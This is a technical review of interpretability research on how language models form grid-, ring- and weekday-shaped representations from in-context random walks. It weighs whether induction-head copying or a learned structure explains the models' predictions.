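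The timing suggests that the grid causes the accuracy, but it can't establish this. One process could produce both, with its effect on the vectors showing up before its effect on the predictions.

### The test against memorisation

Park and colleagues considered a simpler explanation, in which the model just repeats what it has seen follow each word. Their baseline assumes that a model predicts perfectly from a word once that word has appeared in the context. With $n$ words and a context of length $l$, and treating each word as an independent random draw, the chance that a given word has already appeared is

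$$p_{\text{seen}} = 1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

For a grid of 25 words, this gives 0.87 after 50 words. A stricter version that requires two appearances gives 0.60. Llama's accuracy followed neither curve. It rose slowly until a fairly sharp turning point, then much faster. The turning point came later for larger grids, growing roughly as a power of the grid's size. Park and colleagues suggest that it may come when the steps seen so far link most of the words into one connected piece, though they call the analogy loose and their graphs too small to test it.

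This comparison rules out perfect copying after one or two exposures, but not imperfect copying that improves with repetition. On honeycombs, Llama generally scored below both curves, so it did worse than a perfect copier would. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) uses similar curves in repeating the grid task on models of up to 3 billion parameters. It treats the curves as showing when copying becomes possible, not as an upper limit on what a model that learns the graph could achieve.

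### How an induction circuit copies

Arditi proposed that the model solves the task with induction circuits, a copying mechanism that Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models in 2021. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. Suppose the walk goes from "apple" to "bird" and later returns to "apple".

In an early layer, a previous-token head at "bird" attends to the "apple" just before it and copies information about "apple" into the vector at "bird", which now contains something like a tag meaning "comes after apple". At the second "apple", an induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches this tag, so it attends to "bird". It copies information about "bird" into the stream at the second "apple", which makes "bird" more likely as the next prediction. The circuit needs at least two layers because the induction head has to read what the previous-token head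 wrote.

The rule is the same for any pair of words, so the circuit can copy sequences that never occurred in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of itself, then checking which heads attend to the token that came after the current one in the first copy. Because the tokens are random, knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

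Induction heads also depend more on context than previous-token heads do. When Adler and colleagues ranked heads by how much context-specific work they do, three induction heads were in the top twenty, and the previous-token heads that feed them were near the bottom. A previous-token head always attends to the token just before the current one, whereas the position an induction head attends to depends on an earlier pattern in the text.

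Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, but described their evidence for large models as mainly correlational. Later research has narrowed this claim. Kapl and colleagues cite findings that learning a task from worked examples depends mainly on "function-vector" heads, which pass on information about the task, although many of these heads behave like induction heads early in training.

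For a random walk, however, copying is enough. Every word that followed "apple" earlier is a neighbour of "apple", so repeating any of them is a valid step. If "bird" and "house" have both followed it, an induction head can split its attention between them and give each some of the probability. A model could score close to 1 this way without representing any relation between words more than one step apart on the grid.

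### Switching off the heads

Arditi scored all 1,024 of Llama's heads on repeated random sequences, then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero during the grid task. The table shows approximate accuracy late in the walk.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Visible |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | Visible |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | Lost |
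| 32 random other heads | 0.85 | Not shown |

Removing just four induction heads also lowered accuracy, to about 0.60, and removing two previous-token heads lowered it slightly more. Without the top induction heads, accuracy still improved as the walk got longer, but it levelled off when the top previous-token heads were removed instead.

Other models and tasks show a similar dependence on induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing the induction heads from two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, made them perform at chance on artificial sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

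The row for induction heads is the more informative one in the table. The grid was still there, but accuracy had more than halved, so the grid alone isn't enough for good predictions. The remaining accuracy of 0.40, about twice the chance level, could come from weaker copying heads outside the top 32 or from some use of the grid.

Removing previous-token heads is harder to interpret because it also disables the induction heads that depend on them. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested this dependence in three other models. Removing eight or nine previous-token heads cut correct completions of repeated sequences to zero in two models and nearly to zero in the third. But the intact models had completed less than 5 per cent correctly, and in the third model removing random heads caused most of the same drop. If Llama's circuits work in this way, switching off its previous-token heads removes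 both the grid and the copying, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show which loss caused it.

Two smaller weaknesses are that Arditi judged from the plots whether the grid survived, without reporting its energy, and that the random control heads did not have to come from the same layers as the heads under test. But the gap between 0.85 and 0.40 is too large for either weakness to cast much doubt on the importance of induction heads.

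### How copying could produce a grid

If the model solves the task by copying, something else must explain why its vectors form a grid. Arditi attributes the grid to a side effect of previous-token heads. At each mention of "apple", such a head adds some of the preceding word's vector, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. The centroid of "apple" over many mentions is therefore roughly the vector for "apple" plus an average of its neighbours' vectors.

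A ring of four words shows why this brings neighbours together. Give the words orthonormal vectors $e_1$ to $e_4$, which have length one and are at right angles to each other. The squared distance between any two of them is 2, so nothing in their arrangement indicates which words are neighbours. Now add to each word the average of its two neighbours:

$$\tilde{e}_1 = e_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(e_2 + e_4), \qquad \tilde{e}_2 = e_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 + e_3), \qquad \tilde{e}_3 = e_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}(e_2 + e_4)$$

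The difference between neighbours 1 and 2 is

$$\tilde{e}_1 - \tilde{e}_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 - e_2 - e_3 + e_4)$$

and its squared length is $4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 1$. Opposite words 1 and 3 have the same neighbours and receive the same addition, so their difference is still $e_1 - e_3$, with a squared length of 2. Mixing has halved the squared distance between neighbours and left opposite words as far apart as before. The Dirichlet energy, which counts each of the four pairs of neighbours twice, falls from $8 \times 2 = 16$ to $8 \times 1 = 8$.

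The four words now form a square, with sides of length 1 and diagonals of length $\sqrt{2}$. A square is flat, so two principal components show all of it. Arditi did the same calculation for the 4-by-4 grid, starting from sixteen random vectors with 4,096 numbers each. PCA showed a shapeless cloud before mixing and a clear grid after one round.

Neighbour mixing can also account for Park and colleagues' ring, even though only half the steps in their list of random pairs go from a word to its neighbour. The second word of each pair follows a neighbour, which is mixed into it. The first word follows an arbitrary word from the previous pair, but over many pairs these arbitrary words add about the same average to every centroid, which leaves the distances between centroids unchanged.

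Vectors for single mentions in the real model also fit the explanation. Arditi plotted the vectors from the last 200 positions of a walk on the same axes as the centroids. Mentions of "math" after "plane" tended to fall between the centroids for "plane" and "math", while those after "egg" tended to fall between the centroids for "egg" and "math".

Ransome (2026) also repeated the experiment in a blog post, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, and found further support by comparing the planes in which the grid appeared. Ten walks over one fixed grid gave similar planes, but when the same words were given new positions on the grid, the planes were barely related. Ransome had expected the same words to give similar planes wherever they were placed. Neighbour mixing explains why they don't, because moving a word gives it different neighbours, which changes what is added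 to it.

### Where simple mixing falls short

Arditi acknowledges that attention heads do not copy vectors unchanged. A single head in Llama can carry at most 128 of the 4,096 dimensions. The vector that arrives at "apple" may therefore be quite different from the ordinary vector for "bird".

This could undermine the explanation entirely. In the four-word ring, suppose the head turns each neighbour's vector $e_j$ into a new vector $u_j$ at right angles to all the original ones. Word 1 becomes $e_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(u_2 + u_4)$ and word 2 becomes $e_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(u_1 + u_3)$. The squared distance between these neighbours rises from 2 to 3, while opposite words stay at 2, and the energy rises from 16 to 24. An induction head could use such a tag, but the tag would push neighbours apart. Mixing can create the grid only if the copied information keeps some resemblance to the original word's vector.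 The mentions of "math" that fall between two centroids suggest that some of it does, at least in the plane of the plot.

Mixing with the previous word also doesn't fully explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words. Previous-token heads work from the second word of the walk, so if this mixing were the only cause, the grid should appear much sooner.

The delay probably isn't caused by averaging over too few visits. Each mention of "apple" follows only one of its neighbours, so a centroid needs mentions with different predecessors to approximate the average of all the neighbours. Park and colleagues had sixteen walks and a window of 50 tokens, which makes 800 vectors, or about 50 per word. The window also stays the same length, so a centroid late in the walk averages over no more visits than one from soon after the first 50 words.

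Ransome's version of the experiment makes it even less likely that too few mentions of each word explain the early plots. It used a single walk and averaged only the last four mentions of each word, yet the grid appeared within 900 words, so four mentions are enough late in the walk. Too small a sample may blur the very first plots, but after that the vectors for single mentions must be changing as the context grows.

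### Smoothing across the text and the layers

*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) offers a theoretical explanation for that change. At "apple", an attention head may attend to many earlier mentions of "apple" and its neighbours, not only to the previous word, so the model can average over past visits before researchers compute a centroid.

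Yang and colleagues assume that each layer divides its attention among four kinds of target: earlier mentions of the same word, mentions of its neighbours, words of any kind, and the first token of the text. They also assume that attention is spread fairly evenly along the text and gives each target word weight in proportion to how often it has appeared. They prove that, under these conditions, the vectors for a word settle towards a fixed vector that depends only on the word. Up to slowly growing logarithmic terms, the remaining difference at position $k$ is at most $\gamma/\sqrt{k}$, where $\gamma$ is a constant for the layer, so four times as much text roughly halves the bound. That would explain why four mentions are enough for a clear picture late in the walk, since each one already reflects many earlier visits.

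The settled vectors then change from layer to layer. If $z_x$ is the settled vector for word $x$, attention turns it into

$$z_x' = \rho_A\, z_x + \rho_B \sum_{y} \frac{w_{xy}}{d_x}\, z_y + c$$

where $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ are the shares of attention that go to the same word and to its neighbours. The fractions $w_{xy}/d_x$ add up to one and give more weight to neighbours that the walk visits more often. The vector $c$ is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect their distances. This is Arditi's neighbour mixing with adjustable amounts, repeated in every layer.

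Repeated mixing acts as a smoothing filter. Any arrangement of the words is a sum of patterns, some changing gradually across the grid and others changing abruptly from one word to the next. Mixing weakens the abrupt patterns relative to the gradual ones. Yang and colleagues prove that the gradual patterns dominate completely in the limit of a very long text and a very deep network. These patterns look like a grid in a PCA plot. A word's ordinary meaning is unrelated to its random place on the grid, so much of that meaning belongs to the abrupt patterns and fades with them.

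The four-word ring also shows why the energy falls without reaching zero. One round of mixing removes the pattern in which words 1 and 3 shift in one direction and words 2 and 4 in the opposite direction. It doesn't change the patterns that go once around the ring, so further rounds change neither the square nor its energy of 8. When Yang and colleagues measured Llama's layers, total energy fell with depth while the energy in the smoothest patterns rose, as the theory predicts.

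They also explain why the outer words are squeezed together in the original picture. Park and colleagues had attributed this to the walk visiting the edge less often. In the theory, the effect comes through attention, which gives more weight to neighbours the model has seen more often, so the model in effect smooths over a grid with stronger links in the middle. A drawing based on these weighted links closely resembles the one from Llama's vectors.

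Yang and colleagues make substantial assumptions. They take the attention as given and calculate its effect on the vectors, but a real transformer computes its attention from the vectors. They also assume that the MLP layers don't undo the smoothing, and their result describes the limit of many layers, whereas Llama has 32. As support, they report that over 72 per cent of attention in Llama went to the same word, its neighbours or the first token. This is weaker support than it seems, because attention to the first token adds the same thing to every word, and on a 4-by-4 grid a head that attended to words at random would still put about a quarter of its weight on the current word and its neighbours.

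Mixing works only if a word keeps part of its own vector. If a layer replaced each vector in the four-word ring with the average of its neighbours, words 1 and 3 would become identical. Attention to earlier mentions of the same word can preserve that part, and so can the residual connection, which Yang and colleagues leave out of their main model. In an appendix, they show that including the residual connection increases the word's own share and slows the smoothing, but does not prevent it as long as the gradual patterns have enough of an advantage.

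The theory also predicts that a model should tolerate mistakes in the walk. Yang and colleagues made 1 per cent of the steps jump to a random word. With enough context, the model stopped predicting invalid steps. However, a copying circuit could do the same if the researchers counted only the model's most likely next word, because a valid successor would have appeared far more often than any random one. The experiment therefore supports the prediction without favouring smoothing over copying. The theory describes only the vectors, so it doesn't predict when accuracy should rise.

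### Byproduct or part of the calculation

Arditi concludes that the grid is "a byproduct of how the model solves the task", though the conference abstract for the post says only that it "may be" one. Copying heads can create the grid, but that doesn't show it is a byproduct, because later layers might still use it.

In an appendix to their original paper, Park and colleagues changed the grid coordinates directly by setting the first two principal components of the current word's vector to match those of another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word on the grid in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent without the change. Changing three components raised the figure to 68 per cent. They describe the method as rudimentary and the causal link as incomplete.

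Ransome instead removed three dimensions in which the grid appeared, which lowered accuracy from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent. Removing three random dimensions had no effect. Switching off the top 32 copying heads lowered accuracy to 28 per cent, and also removing the grid's three dimensions lowered it to 20 per cent, close to chance. Ransome infers that the grid is a significant part of how these heads help the model predict.

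Both results show that the model uses something in those directions, but it may not be the grid, because the same coordinates also distinguish the sixteen words. Changing the coordinates of "apple" to those of "bird" could make a later induction head look up what followed "bird", and removing the coordinates could make the current word harder to identify. Either change would impair a copying circuit. A better test would disturb the words' relative positions while keeping each word equally easy to identify.

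Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying and real inference about structure operate side by side. They alternated stretches of a grid walk and a ring walk over the same sixteen words. With equal amounts of each, PCA showed both shapes at once, in perpendicular directions. They maintain that copying circuits would have produced one blended shape. But neighbour mixing could also produce two separate shapes. It would add a word's grid neighbours and ring neighbours to its vector, and PCA could separate the two patterns because a gradual change across the grid is usually only weakly correlated with a gradual change around the ring.

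Their measurements of the ring alone are also less clear than the plots. Normalised Dirichlet energy should have fallen if neighbours were getting closer, but it went from 0.785 early in the walk to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens, with an uncertainty of 0.076. Both values are below the roughly 1.07 expected of unrelated vectors, so there is some ring structure, but these numbers don't show that it grew stronger.

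Kowalyshyn and colleagues also patched activations between grid and ring walks that ended on the same word. Moving the final vector from one walk to the other at layer 16 shifted the model's preference about 60 per cent of the way towards the neighbours in the source walk. From layer 26 onward, moving the vector made the model favour even neighbours that had never appeared next to the current word in the receiving walk. They take this as evidence against pure copying. But the source walk was 1,400 tokens long and would almost certainly have included those steps, so an induction head could have copied them into the vector before the researchers moved it.

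Adding a single average difference between grid and ring vectors also moved the preference up to 45 per cent of the way towards the grid, while random vectors of the same length did almost nothing. The stream therefore contains some general information about which kind of walk the model is reading, and that information influences the next word. A model that had inferred the grid should be able to do more with it than continue the walk, but *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori et al., 2026) found that models often fail to. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that models encode the graph equally well with or without worked examples of how to use it.

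## Whether the model can use the grid it has formed

Finding a grid in a model's vectors shows that the vectors contain it, but the rest of the model may not use it. A probe might also recover the number of letters in "apple" from its vector, but that wouldn't show that the model uses word length to choose the next step of the walk. To show that a model uses a structure, researchers have to change the structure and see whether the output changes, or set a task that the model can't do without it.

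*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, by Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, has terms for this difference. A representation is "deployable" in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there. It is "inert" if an observer can decode it but the model doesn't use it. It is "flexibly deployable" if the model can also use it in contexts other than the one that produced it. A grid that only helps the model continue the walk would be deployable but not flexibly deployable.

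### When the answer comes a few tokens later

Lepori and colleagues tested four open chat models: the 4, 12 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 3, and OLMo-2-13B. They arranged words in 4-by-4 and 5-by-5 grids and in lines of 16 and 25 words. The models read random walks over the grids and random pairs of neighbouring words from the lines.

The researchers first checked that the structures formed. Besides Dirichlet energy, they used distance correlation, which compares the distance between two words' vectors with the number of steps between the words in the structure. The structures generally became clearer with more context, but in OLMo the 16-word line appeared quickly and collapsed much later. For each model and structure, they therefore chose the context length with the highest distance correlation, which gave the model a good chance of having a structure to use.

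They then compared two ways of presenting the same walk. In one, the walk was in the model's own reply, which software can fill in beforehand, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply, after several formatting tokens. Across 1,000 random placements of the words, the models reliably gave a valid next word when they continued the walk, but struggled when they had to answer after the formatting tokens. The structure was about equally clear in both cases, if anything slightly clearer when the walk was in the user's message. Extending the context to 1,500 words or pairs didn't help.

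A copying circuit would produce the same gap between immediate and delayed answers. When the walk continues directly, the current token is a word from the grid, so an induction head can match it with earlier mentions and copy what followed them. After the formatting tokens, the current token has no neighbours on the grid, so the model first has to retrieve the last word of the walk and then look up what followed it earlier. The experiment therefore shows that a clear grid isn't enough for a delayed answer, but not that the model used the grid when it answered immediately.

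### Inferring "two steps down"

In the second test, the model finishes the walk and then reads pairs of words that follow a hidden rule, such as "two steps down". If "math" is two squares below "apple", one pair might be "apple" and "math". The model then gets a new word and has to give its partner, rather than the next step of the walk.

Lepori and colleagues tested the rules "one step down" and "two steps down", plus a rule on the larger grid that moves two squares one way and one square the other. They usually gave the models ten example pairs. All four models performed poorly, and accuracy on the 4-by-4 grid reached about 40 per cent with both the one-step and two-step rules. Longer walks didn't help the largest Gemma model, and neither did putting the whole task in the user's message.

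Even 40 per cent accuracy may not reflect any use of the grid. For the one-step rule, a model can ignore the examples and copy a random neighbour of the new word from the walk. Lepori and colleagues calculated that this strategy would be right 33.3 per cent of the time on the 4-by-4 grid and 53.3 per cent on the 16-word line.

Copying a neighbour doesn't work for the two-step rule, but guessing among the unused words does almost as well as the models did. On a 4-by-4 grid, "two steps down" pairs each of the eight words in the upper half with one in the lower half. The prompt for this rule had six example pairs, which use twelve words, and the question uses a thirteenth. The answer must be one of the remaining three, so guessing among them is right a third of the time.

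The models might also have failed because they couldn't infer the rule. To check this, the researchers kept the example pairs but gave the models each word's coordinates. Some models then scored above 75 per cent on the 4-by-4 grid. The models could use elimination equally well in both versions, so the improvement must come mostly from knowing where the words are. These models could infer the rule from examples but couldn't get the positions they needed from the walk.

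A possible reason is that the grid is weaker in the vectors at the example pairs. Lepori and colleagues found this when they compared the same words in the walk and in the examples. Neighbour mixing predicts it, because each word in the examples follows formatting text instead of one of its neighbours. The clearest grid is therefore in the vectors of the walk, and the model has to retrieve it from there when it reads the examples.

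### Reasoning models from 2025

The same study tested four commercial models from 2025 that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. The models read walks of 1,500 words, or 1,500 pairs for the lines. Some did fairly well on the lines with the one-step and two-step rules, but accuracy fell sharply on the grids. Google and OpenAI have since replaced all four models, so these scores don't measure what current models can do.

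The follow-up tests are still useful because they show where the models fail. Both Gemini models reached the maximum score when given explicit coordinates, so inferring the rule was not the problem. Lepori and colleagues then asked these two models to describe the structure behind a walk. The models often, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size, which counted as a pass even if they put the words in the wrong places. The commercial models scored higher on the rule task, though not perfectly, when they were told the grid's size and that the examples map one position to another.

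Written reasoning had mixed effects. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often made it worse at continuing the walk and applying the rule. Switching reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes made it much better, especially at naming a valid next word on the lines. The researchers speculate that Flash may have then relied on its internal vectors instead of a faulty written analysis, but the test can't confirm this because nobody outside Google can inspect those vectors.

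### Worked problems from other grids

The most direct retest, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, September 2026), gave open models the two-step task after up to 32 solved problems. Each solved problem had its own walk, example pairs and answer, with the words in new places. Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar, presenting the task three times with the same words in the same places, and the models still did poorly.

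With the new prompts, three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters improved on all five structures tested, including a triangular grid and a grid whose edges wrap around. The gains levelled off as the number of solved problems grew. The models improved even when the solved problems used a different kind of grid from the question. Llama 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 models also improved.

Matsutani and colleagues blocked some shortcuts. They left out lines, where a model can copy the word two places earlier, and dropped questions whose answer stood exactly two places from the question word in the walk. A model could still answer by elimination. In their sample prompt, the final walk contains fifteen fruits, and only "plum" and "cucumber" are unused when the question comes. The answer is "cucumber". A model could easily learn this trick from solved problems, because on this grid each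 one ends with a word that its example pairs have not used. The researchers acknowledge that such shortcuts account for part of the gain.

The accuracy figures therefore can't settle whether the models used the grid, and the measurements inside the models matter more. Matsutani and colleagues trained a probe that turns each word's average vector $h_u$ into a few coordinates, two for most of the grids, and predicts from the distance between two words whether they are neighbours:

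$$z_u = W^\top h_u, \qquad p_{uv} = \sigma\big(\beta - \|z_u - z_v\|^2\big)$$

Here training sets the matrix $W$ and the number $\beta$, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The closer two words are in the probe's coordinates, the more likely they are to be neighbours.

The probe worked about equally well regardless of how many solved problems came first, and normalised Dirichlet energy barely changed. So the models didn't improve by forming a better grid. But the grid appeared in different directions of the residual stream when the prompt included solved problems, and a probe trained on those prompts failed on prompts without them.

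To test whether the model uses the grid, the researchers removed the probe's directions at every layer and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this procedure, twenty times in the reported results, because a single removal could leave information about the grid elsewhere. As a control, they made equally large changes in random directions. Removing the grid's directions reduced the probability of the correct answer more than the control did, and the difference was larger when the prompt contained solved problems. The researchers conclude that solved problems lead to "greater, though still partial" use of the grid.

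This control is good, but removing the grid's directions could still make the fruits harder for the model to tell apart. Solved problems also shifted attention at the end of the prompt from the example pairs towards the walk. If the model relies more on the walk, making the words there harder to tell apart would hurt its performance more, whether or not it uses them as a grid.

As the number of solved problems grew, the words in the example pairs became more grid-like in the last layer of the 4-billion-parameter model. This is harder to explain by copying from the preceding word, because the text just before those words still consisted of formatting. The information must have come from further back, perhaps from earlier mentions in the walk. Lepori and colleagues had found the grid to be weak there, in the words of the example pairs.

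### Moving a word to another square

There is better evidence that models use something in the grid's directions while they continue a walk. After changing the current word's coordinates to those of another word on the grid, Park and colleagues did the same on rings and honeycombs. In each of 1,000 contexts, they moved the current word to each of the other positions in turn. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the new position.

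| Structure | No change | Random vector | Two components | Three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 20% | 17% | 61% | 77% |
| Grid | 17% | 16% | 57% | 68% |
| Honeycomb | 7% | 6% | 30% | 42% |

The effect is large on all three structures, and random vectors produce nothing similar. But the last column fits fairly well with the explanation that the change makes a copying circuit look up the wrong word. Two coordinates are enough to fix a word's place on a flat grid or ring, so a third would add little for a model that used them as a map. However, a third coordinate makes the vector more like the other word's, which a copying circuit would need.

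Even if the model does use these coordinates as positions, it does so while predicting the next step of the walk, the task that produced the grid. This is compatible with the failures Lepori and colleagues found, since a model can be able to use a structure for one task but not another.

Ransome's replication extends the result to other shapes, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses the grid. The three directions that Ransome removed came from walks over a single arrangement of words, and the test used only ten prompts. The control was also weak because three random directions out of 4,096 contain, on average, less than 0.1% of the variation, so removing them was almost certain to have no effect. A fairer control would remove three directions along which the words differ just as much but which don't show the grid.

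Ransome also removed the same three directions together with the two strongest copying heads, and accuracy fell further than with either change alone. Ransome infers that other parts of the model help to build the grid, and that the two heads also contribute in some other way. That may be right, but the larger drop could also occur if both changes weaken the same copying circuit and their effects add up.

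### Straighter paths through the walk

Another approach looks at the path that the vectors trace as the model reads. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured how sharply this path turns from one token to the next. If $x_k$ is the vector of token $k$ at some layer, the step to the next token is $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$, and the curvature is the angle between two successive steps:

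$$c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1} \cdot v_k}{\|v_{k+1}\|\,\|v_k\|}\right)$$

Three vectors in order along a straight line have a curvature of 0 degrees, and a right-angled turn has a curvature of 90 degrees. The researchers average this angle over a short sequence. "Straightening" is the average in the first layer minus the average in a later one, so a positive value means the path has become straighter. They hypothesize that a straight path makes the next token easier to predict because the model can continue the line.

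Gemma-2-27B, a base model from Google, received walks over a 6-by-6 grid of words. The experiment measured the path of the model's activations over five-word test walks placed early or late in the text. With a long context, compared with a short one, the model gave higher scores to neighbours and lower scores to other words, and the path in the middle layers was straighter by 0.75 standard deviations. Across five context lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens, average straightening correlated at 0.99 with the scores of valid neighbours and at 0.87 with the gap between neighbours and other words.

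Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare averages at five context lengths, and any two quantities that rise steadily with context will correlate strongly. Hosseini and colleagues made no intervention, so they can't tell whether straightness helps the model predict. It is also unclear how the model could pick the next word here by continuing a line, since each step of the walk is random.

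Mixing could straighten the path as a side effect, without the model predicting anything. Suppose successive words have unrelated vectors of length one, at right angles to each other. Each step from one word to the next then has length $\sqrt{2}$, and the dot product of two consecutive steps is −1 because the middle word enters them with opposite signs. The cosine is therefore −1/2, an angle of 120 degrees. If we add half of the preceding word's vector to each word, then for a stretch of different words the dot product becomes −1/4 and each step's squared length 3/2. The cosine is then −1/6, and the angle falls to about 100 degrees, so the path is straighter. This mixing doesn't depend on context length, but the smoothing over past visits that Yang and colleagues describe does, so that smoothing might explain why the path keeps getting straighter.

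### Does showing the test walk earlier rule out copying?

Hosseini and colleagues argue that the model doesn't rely solely on copying and instead consults a learned representation of the grid. In one condition, they placed the test walk once near the start of the text as well as at the end. They reasoned that if the model copied, the earlier showing should help. However, the scores of valid neighbours differed by only a tenth of a standard deviation ($d = -0.10$), and straightening hardly differed at all.

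The argument depends on the test walk being new in the ordinary long context, but it was new only as a sequence. The researchers kept the full five-word walk and its four-word parts out of the context. They did not exclude its individual word pairs, and an induction head can predict the next word from a single earlier pair.

The pairs in the test walk had almost certainly appeared already. A 6-by-6 grid has 60 links between neighbours, or 120 possible steps counting both directions, so a walk of about 1,000 steps takes each one about eight times on average. Showing the test walk once more raises the count for each of its pairs from about eight to nine, so a copying circuit would also barely improve. Repeating the walk therefore can't show whether the model is copying or using the grid.

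A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Each square of a hidden 4-by-4 grid stood for four words with related meanings, such as four animals or four foods. The walk moved from square to square, and at each step the model saw one of that square's four words, chosen at random. The researchers kept certain pairs of words from neighbouring squares out of the context, then tested the model on them. The model still favoured words from neighbouring squares, though less strongly than when it had seen the pairs. The path also became straighter for the unseen pairs.

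Looser copying might explain the model's success on unseen pairs, though copying exact pairs can't. If "dog" has never come before "bread" in the text but "cat" has, a head that matches similar words could treat "dog" like "cat" and predict "bread", without any representation of how the sixteen squares fit together. The four words at each square have related meanings, which makes this matching easy. If they had nothing in common outside the text, success on unseen pairs would show that the model had learned from the walk which words belong together.

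A model can evidently also use its context well without straightening its path through the answer, so straightness is not a general sign of good context use. Hosseini and colleagues gave the same model worked examples of tasks such as naming a country's capital, and analyzed the cases it answered correctly. With each example, the path became straighter through the repeated formatting between question and answer, but not through the answer itself. On riddles, the path through the answer became less straight after eight examples.

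The word "inert" therefore has a narrow meaning in this research. Four open models with at most 27 billion parameters formed clear grids but made little use of them when they had to answer after a delay or apply a rule. Four commercial models from 2025 also failed to apply the rule on grids, but nobody could check their vectors. None of these failures shows that a transformer can't use such a structure, and the gains from solved problems suggest that how the prompt sets up the task matters a good deal. No experiment has yet shown a model solving a task that can't be solved by copying and elimination, and then failing when researchers disturb the grid but leave each word recognisable.

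## The days of the week in a redefined order

The sixteen words that Park and colleagues placed on a grid had no strong order of their own, so the context had little learned structure to override. The days of the week are a harder case because Tuesday often follows Monday in training text, and models' vectors for the seven days lie on a ring in calendar order. If a text redefines the order of the days, the geometry it implies conflicts with the learned one.

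### The ring that training leaves

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the ring in two open models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped the features that sparse autoencoders had extracted and searched for any group that needed at least two dimensions, not for weekdays in particular. The days lay in a circle in one of these groups, and the months did in another.

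Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace such rings to a regularity in text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the interval between them, so January is to March roughly as April is to June. They proved that a simple word-embedding model trained on such text gives each item coordinates that rise and fall like waves, and they found similar shapes in large language models. If we number the days $i = 0$ to $6$, the first two pairs of coordinates are

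$$a_1\big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi i}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi i}{7}\big), \qquad a_2\big(\cos\tfrac{4\pi i}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{4\pi i}{7}\big)$$

The first pair traces the familiar ring. The second pair makes two turns over the seven days and has a smaller amplitude $a_2$ when the statistics resemble those of calendar words.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. GPT-2 answered only 8 correctly, about as many as guessing would give, although it has the circle too. In Mistral and in Llama 3 8B, the researchers then moved the day's vector to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. Later layers therefore use the place on the circle to identify the day.

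*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers such questions by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers moved the relevant part of the model's state from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Days of the week and hours gave similar results. The inputs combine at the last token in layer 18, but the researchers found no reliable ring at that token until layers 22 to 25.

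Ordinary text leaves the ring's shape almost intact. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, took short web excerpts ending in a weekday and made seven versions of each, one for every day. The vectors for any one day were scattered across excerpts by 0.65 of the ring's radius. Subtracting each excerpt's average over its seven versions reduced the scatter to 0.23. An excerpt mostly adds the same vector to every day, which moves the ring without changing its shape.

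### A new week given as pairs of neighbours

To see whether a context could do more than that, Park and colleagues shuffled the seven days into a new ring in which no day was next to its usual neighbours. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random pairs of new neighbours, as in their earlier ring experiment, and averaged the vectors at the day tokens in layer 21.

The ring of days in their usual order was still there in the first two principal components, while a ring in the redefined order appeared in the third and fourth. Park and colleagues concluded that the structure from the context was present but could not dominate the structure from training.

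"Dominate" refers to size here, since the first principal components show the largest variation. Suppose the seven days lie on a ring of radius 2 in one plane and, in a different order, on a ring of radius 1 in a plane at right angles to it. The first two components show only the larger ring, but each day's position on the smaller ring is just as well defined, and a later layer could read that position without interference from the larger ring.

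At first the model favoured the day's usual neighbours. That preference dropped quickly, and with more pairs the model came to predict neighbours in the new week. So these predictions did not follow the ring that varied most, although an induction circuit could produce them by copying from earlier pairs, without using either ring.

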